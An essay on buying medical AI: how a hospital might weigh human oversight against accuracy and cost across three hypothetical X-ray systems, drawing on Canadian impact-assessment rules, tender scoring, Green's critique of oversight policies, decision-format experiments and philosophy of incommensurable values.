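| Impact level | Human role | Training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | None required | None | None |
| II, moderate | None required | Documentation on the system | None |
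| III, high | A person intervenes at set points and makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | As for level III | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and senior accountability, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. Human involvement still increases with the impact level. Proposals from November 2024 would also have required departments to record each human override and use the records to correct problems.

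The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that assigns a system a level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A system that gets more than half of the risk points reaches level III and needs a human decision-maker. In one published assessment, a system scored 30, which put it at level I.

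The minimum requirement therefore depends on a points total and shares the weaknesses of points totals. If a department gets at least 80% of the safeguard points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points (53%) is at level III, but the deduction lowers it to 76.5 points (45%) and level II, which doesn't require a human to make the decision. Good answers about consultation, data quality and privacy can thus remove the requirement for a human in the loop. The instructions also tell departments that don't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer.

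The directive handles token reviewers better than the GDPR does. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that assist an official, even if the official makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who simply approves the system's output.

### Inside a public tender

Public buyers usually set minimum requirements that every bid must meet, then score the bids that pass on quality and price. The following tender is invented, but its structure is common.

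| Part | What the hospital asks for |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Approval as a medical device |
| Pass or fail | The software holds at least the most uncertain fifth of findings until a doctor decides them |
| Pass or fail | The hospital can halt the software and gets the full review records |
| Quality, 60 points | Joint accuracy in the hospital's trial (45) and oversight beyond the minimum (15) |
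| Price, 40 points | 40 × lowest price ÷ price of this bid |

A fails the second condition. B and C are equally accurate, so both get the full 45 points for accuracy. B gets 15 points for extra oversight and 40 × 6 ÷ 12 = 20 for price, for a total of 80. C gets nothing for extra oversight and 40 for price, so it wins with 85.

If the hospital had moved six points from accuracy to extra oversight, B would have won by one point. Under this formula, B loses 20 points because it costs €6 more per case, so it wins whenever extra oversight is worth more than 20 points. Whoever splits the 60 quality points is therefore, probably without noticing, setting a price on having a doctor for the other 800 cases.

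A failed bid can also distort the price scores. A's €4 is the lowest price. If an official uses it as the benchmark even though A has failed, C gets 26.7 points for price and B gets 13.3, and B wins by 73.3 to 71.7. The hospital should remove failed bids before calculating points, or measure prices against a fixed sum published in advance.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* suggests criteria for real tenders and groups human-in-the-loop design with liability mechanisms and governance structures under "risk and accountability". If evaluators give that group a single mark, generous liability terms can make up for the lack of a human reviewer. A buyer that considers the reviewer essential should make it a separate pass-or-fail requirement. The guide also recommends keeping detailed scoring records and writing responsible-AI requirements into the contract.

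A pass-or-fail condition should be something an evaluator can verify before the hospital signs a contract. A vendor can demonstrate that its software holds a finding until a doctor acts, but it can't guarantee doctors four minutes per case because the hospital sets their schedules. If the tender covers only the vendor's obligations, the hospital can buy a compliant product and use it in a way that defeats the requirement.

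### Green's case against oversight requirements

All of these rules assume that people can perform the required oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that this assumption is mostly wrong. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment on an individual output, so the argument is about humans in the loop. Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

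Some of Green's evidence comes from policing and the courts. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies don't help much, since explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more and automation bias persists after training.

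Requiring human review can do harm if reviewers can't provide the protection expected of them, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court knew about concerns over the tool's errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the tool. Green replies that a tool is useless if it can't change any decision, and that a court unwilling to allow COMPAS without a human had little evidence for allowing it with one.

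Requiring human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who operate the system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considered the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the officers who operated it.

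Green wants agencies to justify a system in writing before adopting it, not to remove the humans and let the algorithm run alone. An agency would first check whether the use is acceptable at all, then how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it wants people and software to work together, it would have to show by experiment that this improves decisions, preferably with laypeople first and then with the professionals who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

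Reading an X-ray for fractures needs little discretion, and A's model is fairly accurate. Green recommends mainly or solely algorithmic decisions in such cases, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. Green's argument is known for its criticism of government algorithms, but here it supports choosing A, provided that A's accuracy holds up under rigorous and transparent testing.

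Green's conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms is too general. Reviewers helped in some of the pooled experiments, and Green mentions child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green's demand for evidence is much better supported, because results vary so much that nobody can assume a particular reviewer will help.

The hospital can turn that demand into a requirement that the doctors and the model together make fewer errors than the model alone. B and C both meet it, but this doesn't show that either is better than A.

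### Accountability without better accuracy

Requiring human oversight can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce errors. Someone whom an agency wrongly accuses of fraud needs an official who can review the case, must give reasons and has the power to withdraw the accusation. Even if officials and software make equally many mistakes, a person facing an official has somebody to argue with and reasons to challenge on appeal. Most of Green's evidence is about the quality of decisions, so it does little to weaken this argument.

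Green answers part of this. A right to ask for human review after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them don't know about the right or can't afford to use it, and the remedy may be slow. And if the accountable person is a junior member of staff who can't change the system, something like the Detroit case is likely to happen again.

Both points are good reasons to rewrite the requirement as one for a senior person who is accountable for the decision to use the system, and for an effective route of appeal. System A can meet both conditions with a clinical director and an appeals desk, so the argument supports a minimum requirement, but not the one that rules out every system except B.

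But appeals protect patients less well than they protect benefit claimants. A claimant knows that the agency has refused the money, while a patient with a missed fracture is told that nothing is broken and has no reason to contest the finding until the pain gets worse. Only a check before the finding takes effect can help with such errors, and its value depends on how many of the missed fractures the doctors find.

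### When the excluded system makes fewer errors

The hospital's requirement excludes A, the most accurate of the three systems. Choosing C instead adds 32 errors and €20,000 in costs per 10,000 cases. At the €3,000 per error that the panel's weights imply, the total loss is €116,000. If the requirement leaves only B, the loss is €176,000. The panel may think the doctors' oversight is worth that, but a pass-or-fail table doesn't show these sums, so someone has to calculate them separately.

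The loss can be much larger. If doctors caught only 20% of errors, as inexperienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, B would make 902 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with A's 600. The loss also grows as models improve. If A's vendor released a version that was 99% accurate, A would make 100 errors in 10,000 cases, while C would still make 632. The requirement would then result in 532 additional errors, up from 32 when the hospital wrote it.

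Adding doctors to the new version would let it meet the requirement, but the requirement's wording again makes a big difference. With the usual figures for the doctors, errors more than double for a model this accurate if doctors decide every case. If they decide only the most uncertain fifth of cases, and that fifth contains half of the model's errors, errors rise from 100 to 114.

A panel member who accepts 32 extra errors to preserve a right to a human decision may not accept 532. Anyone with such a limit is weighing the right against error counts, even though some people will object to doing so. The hospital can put the limit in the rule. It could require a doctor for the most uncertain fifth of cases unless an excluded system would make at least 200 fewer errors in 10,000. The limit has to be in the tender from the start, since a public buyer generally can't waive a published condition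 after opening the bids.

The hospital could also accept any arrangement that a vendor shows to be at least as protective, which is roughly how the amended AI Act treats products under other safety laws. And it could give the requirement an expiry date, so the panel has to review new trial results before renewing it.

An organization has less discretion when the requirement comes from the law. The hospital can't write its own exception to Article 22, however many errors A would avoid. Canadian departments can ask a government review board for an exception to their directive, but they have to identify the requirement and explain why they can't comply with it.

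## Comparing options without a common scale

A hospital that doesn't want to score human oversight, or make it a pass-or-fail condition, can describe it in words. Its panel then chooses between "94%, €4, no review" and "93.68%, €6, a doctor decides the uncertain fifth of cases". The panel should know beforehand that people choose differently when one feature of an option is given as a number and another isn't.

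### Numbers beside words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. People chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect, and the researchers randomly varied which respect appeared as a number. One experiment offered a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% in the second.

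The researchers call this "quantification fixation". It appeared in all eight of their main experiments.

| Choice | People compared | Chose an option when its strength was a number | Chose the same option when its weakness was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee to promote | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% |
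| Worker to hire, for a real bonus | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, real donation, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Public works project | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Charity, real donation, US national sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Two other groups in the promotion experiment saw both respects in the same form. Of those who saw only numbers, 27.9% chose the employee who was more likely to advance, compared with 32.7% of those who saw only words, a difference that could be due to chance. So mixing the forms seems to have caused the shift. Missing information can't explain it, because the researchers told participants what each phrase meant in numbers ("almost certain" was 95%).

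Chang and colleagues think people rely on numbers because numbers are easy to compare. When they replaced 75/100 and 25/100 with the awkward fractions 51/68 and 23/92 in the public works experiment, the shift towards the numbered attribute disappeared. In the national sample, the effect was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, while actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. A panel of finance and engineering staff who are confident with numbers may therefore be more likely to favour numbered attributes.

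None of these experiments involved choosing an AI system. Most participants spent two or three minutes on an online survey, whereas a hospital panel has weeks and must defend its choice. The researchers also suggest that people may lean away from numbers in moral choices, where putting a figure on something can feel distasteful, and some panel members will feel that way about oversight. My best guess from this evidence is still that a mixed table favours A.

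A related problem is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 116 students priced second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary ($27 against $19). Those who saw only one offered more for the smaller ($24 against $20), though this second difference was statistically weak. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, even for people who don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

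A numerical feature can still be hard to judge. When 112 students set salaries for two programmers, those who saw only one candidate relied on grades and gave little weight to whether the candidate had written 10 or 70 programs. In another study, 202 students priced CD players that differed in capacity and in a technical measure of distortion. The order of the prices depended on whether students saw the players together or separately, unless Hsee told them the range of distortion on the market.

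These studies weren't about AI systems either, but they suggest that separate presentations could bias the hospital in a different way. If the vendors come a week apart, "a doctor decides every case" sounds good by itself, while few people know whether 93.68% is good for this task, which would favour B. The panel should see the offers side by side, along with a reference point such as the accuracy of the hospital's own doctors without software.

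The panel can also read a version of the table written entirely in words before the mixed one. If its preference changes, the format is probably affecting the choice. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises presenters to stress the magnitude of whatever they can't quantify. For C, that could mean explaining that a doctor decides the findings for 2,000 of every 10,000 patients, and that these patients' images are the hardest for the model. The panel should write such descriptions itself, since a vendor would have an incentive to exaggerate.

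### No shared unit, or no verdict

A better layout can't help if neither system is better. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) describes two things as incommensurable if they "lack a common measure". Wrong findings and answerable doctors have no shared unit until someone decides how to trade one against the other. Two things are incomparable if no verdict is possible, whether "better", "worse", "equal" or anything else.

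Philosophers don't use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some treat them as synonyms, and others call two options incommensurable only if neither is better and they aren't equally good. For a buyer, the useful distinction is between having no common unit for measuring oversight and performance, and having no answer to how the systems compare overall.

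Options can be easy to compare even when they don't share a unit. A system that sends one image in 10,000 to a doctor and makes 3,000 more errors than A is clearly worse than A, even without an exchange rate between oversight and errors. The hospital therefore can't refuse to compare A and C just because oversight has no unit. But A and C are much closer, and that comparison may not have a clear answer.

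### A slightly cheaper A

Suppose the panel studies A and C carefully and thinks neither is better. It may conclude that they are tied. A's vendor then cuts its price from €4 to €3.90 a case, which saves €1,000 per 10,000 cases. If the panel still doesn't think A is better than C, the two weren't tied. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than C.
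2. The cheaper A is better than the original A.
3. The cheaper A is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C.
5. So A and C are not equally good.

A panel member can reject the third step. Anyone who says the €1,000 decides the choice did think the systems were tied. But a panel that accepts the first three steps has a view that no weighted total can express, because if A and C had the same total, any price cut would put A ahead.

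The panel may also hesitate because it doesn't know enough. If C's doctors catch 40% of the errors they see, C makes 72 more errors than A in 10,000 cases. If they catch 60%, it makes 8 fewer. A saving of €1,000 is trivial compared with that uncertainty, so the panel's reluctance to switch isn't evidence of its values. Some philosophers think that all apparent cases of incommensurability come from missing knowledge. The panel can check whether its own case does by asking whether it would still hesitate if it knew the error rates exactly, and if it wouldn't, it needs a longer trial.

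### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and slightly improving the legal career doesn't make it better than the musical one. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, but that a person can still choose reasonably because there are good reasons for both. On this view, the hospital would be justified in buying either A or C, and further analysis wouldn't show that one is better.

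Ruth Chang thinks that options like these can be compared, and that one option can be better than, worse than, equal to or "on a par" with another. Her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The example uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. A small change in one respect shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

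The same argument applies to the hospital. A version of C with 3,000 extra errors is clearly worse than A. If those errors are removed one at a time, and no single removal can make the systems incomparable, then the real C is also comparable with A. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

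A third group, including the philosopher John Broome, thinks that "better" is itself vague in these cases, much as "bald" is vague for someone with thinning hair. Raz and Ruth Chang would say it is false that A is better than C, while on the vagueness view it is neither true nor false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't establish strict incomparability, because it doesn't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. If the vagueness view is right, a panel that sets weights is partly deciding what "better" will mean for this purchase.

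Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that how people may choose between options depends on whether the options are incomparable, vaguely related or on a par. As far as their merits go, a person may flip a coin in the first two cases, but never when the options are on a par. A hospital would struggle to defend a coin flip to the losing vendor in any case. On all three views, it may choose either A or C, but it shouldn't claim that a formula determined its choice.

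That freedom can become expensive over several contracts. Suppose the hospital starts with A at €4, moves to C because neither system seems better, and later returns to A at €4.10 for the same reason. Each decision was defensible, but the hospital now pays more for the system it had at the start. Broome argues that people who reverse a choice should disown the earlier one, while Ruth Chang argues that committing to an option creates a new reason to stay with it. Under either view, the next panel needs to know why the last one chose as it did, so the reasons should be in writing.

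### Hard choices and the human in the loop

Ruth Chang calls a choice between options on a par a "hard choice". Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) explains that the term doesn't mean a choice that is psychologically difficult or made with too little information. The idea applies beyond careers and marriages, and Chang's *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021) argues that government policies can also be on a par.

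Current AI systems can't represent such a choice. According to *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's account of a talk Chang gave in February 2025, a machine asked to compare two options either picks one or declares a tie. Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and ask a person for input. That person can commit to an option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it, or drift into it without committing. A machine might predict which option the person will commit to, but it can't commit on their behalf.

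*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. If that is right, a hospital that gives its table to such an agent could receive a firm ranking of A and C with no warning that the choice between them was still open.

Chang's human in the loop has a different job from the hospital's reviewers. C sends doctors the cases in which its model is uncertain, and Chang explicitly distinguishes uncertainty from hard choices. A bone is either broken or not, even when the image is unclear. Deciding whether to operate on a frail patient may be a hard choice, and so may deciding which AI system to buy. Chang's argument therefore supports having people choose treatments and AI systems, but does little to justify paying doctors to read images.

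### Stating the implied price

The hospital can describe oversight in words, without scoring it, and still work out what it gives up for more oversight. It also does not need to convert errors into euros.

| Choice, per 10,000 cases | Extra errors | Extra cost | Extra findings that a doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| C instead of A | 32 | €20,000 | 2,000 |
| B instead of C | 0 | €60,000 | 8,000 |

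The panel then says whether the remaining purposes of oversight, such as answerability and practice for doctors, are worth that. As before, it leaves out the errors doctors catch and anything A could offer with a clinical director and an appeals desk.

A useful record includes the drawbacks the panel accepted, its reason for accepting them and what would change the decision. For example, the panel might write that it chose C because it wants doctors to keep deciding the most difficult images, that it accepts 32 more errors and €20,000 in costs as a result, and that it will reconsider if a longer trial finds more than 70 extra errors. Someone who disagrees can then dispute a specific claim, such as whether deciding difficult images preserves doctors' skills.

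The panel can also use the two prices to check whether its reason is consistent. Moving from A to C costs €10 for each finding that a doctor decides, before counting the extra errors. Moving from C to B costs €7.50 per finding and adds no errors. If the panel chose C because every patient deserves an answerable doctor, it should consider the move to B better value than the move to C. To stop at C, it needs a reason why the first 2,000 findings matter more than the other 8,000, such as wanting doctors to practise on difficult images.

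The quantification experiments show a weakness in this method. Errors and costs appear as numbers, while most of the benefits of oversight are described in words, so the layout may bias the panel towards A. One precaution is to ask the question in reverse. If the hospital already used C, would the panel take doctors off 2,000 findings to save €20,000 and avoid 32 errors? A panel that would refuse to switch in either direction hasn't yet found a reason for its choice, and may simply prefer whichever system is already in use.

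### Is this pricing in disguise?

An economist could object that the panel's choices do put a price on oversight. Choosing C over A implies that C's oversight is worth at least 32 errors and €20,000 to the panel, and turning down B implies that having a doctor decide the other 8,000 findings is worth less than €60,000 to it.

This is partly right, because each decision sets a limit on the price, and the limits get tighter as decisions accumulate. If the hospital accepts this deal for X-rays and refuses a much better one for heart scans, someone can fairly ask why. But a limit commits the panel to less than a weight does. Under its weights, the panel valued full review at €14.40 a case and applied related rates to every offer, including ones nobody had seen, whereas accepting C at its actual cost sets no such rate.

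If A and C are on a par, even the limits are doubtful. With C at €20,000, the panel could reasonably choose either one, so choosing C doesn't show that it thinks C is better. There may be no exact sum at which choosing C stops being defensible.

Raz offers a reason to refuse the comparison altogether. People offered money to leave their spouse for a month are usually indignant. Raz thinks refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. This doesn't mean companionship is worth more than any sum, and he doesn't think people who take the money act against reason. A patients' representative could feel the same way about putting a price on being heard by a person.

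That objection is weaker for a hospital than for a marriage. Hospitals trade care against money whenever they set staffing levels, and C's extra costs and errors will occur whether or not anyone records them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that two goods may have no true ranking if comparing them serves no practical purpose. Ruth Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods anyway, as a hospital with three bids and one budget must. The hospital can respect the representative's view by not assigning a value to being heard, but it should still disclose any extra costs and errors that come with its choice.

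### A profile instead of a total

The hospital can report all of this as a profile, which gives the result on each criterion without adding them up. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) presents one designed for audits. It has 56 criteria covering a system's data, model, code and wider setting. An auditor marks each criterion as satisfactory or not, or on a scale such as poor to excellent. The results appear as arcs in four rings, coloured from red for the worst to green for the best.

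Gursoy and Kakadiaris write that some criteria, including most documentation criteria, can be assessed only qualitatively. They also consider it "not feasible" to reduce the results to one score or a pass-or-fail decision without considering the system's social and legal context. A hospital knows its patients and its legal duties, so it could still combine the results into one score if it could defend its method.

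Human oversight is one of the 56 criteria. A system with no human oversight can't satisfy this criterion in any application, and riskier applications require more human involvement. A would fail as sold. C is harder to mark because a doctor decides some findings and perhaps nobody sees the others. Gursoy and Kakadiaris leave detailed marking guidelines to future work, so two auditors could reasonably give C different colours.

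A short profile for the hospital could look like this. The ranges show what happens if doctors catch between 40% and 60% of the errors they see.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10,000 cases | 600 | 632 (542 to 722) | 632 (592 to 672) |
| Cost per 10,000 cases | €40,000 | €120,000 | €60,000 |
| Who decides | The software | A doctor | A doctor for 2,000 findings, the software for 8,000 |
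| Who answers for a finding | A clinical director, if the hospital names one | The doctor who decided it | The doctor for 2,000 findings, a named director for the rest |
| Practice for doctors | None | All images | Images the model finds difficult |
| If the model's accuracy fell to 70% | 70% of findings right | About 84% right | Depends on how many of the new errors the model flags |

The profile preserves details that a total would hide, such as the much wider range of errors for B. But to choose a system, the panel still has to decide which rows matter most and whether a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. Readers may also create a total without noticing. If they count the green arcs on a system card, they give every criterion the same weight, so human oversight counts no more than having a data dictionary.

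The order of the steps also matters. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose that military simulations use measurable ethical criteria to narrow down the possible courses of action. The commander chooses from the few that remain, and only then considers any principles that nobody could measure. This keeps invented numbers out of the final choice, but an option that is strong on an unmeasured principle may be eliminated before the commander sees it. The hospital would have the same problem if it made a shortlist using accuracy and price. A is better than B and C on both, so B and C would be eliminated before the panel could consider their doctors.
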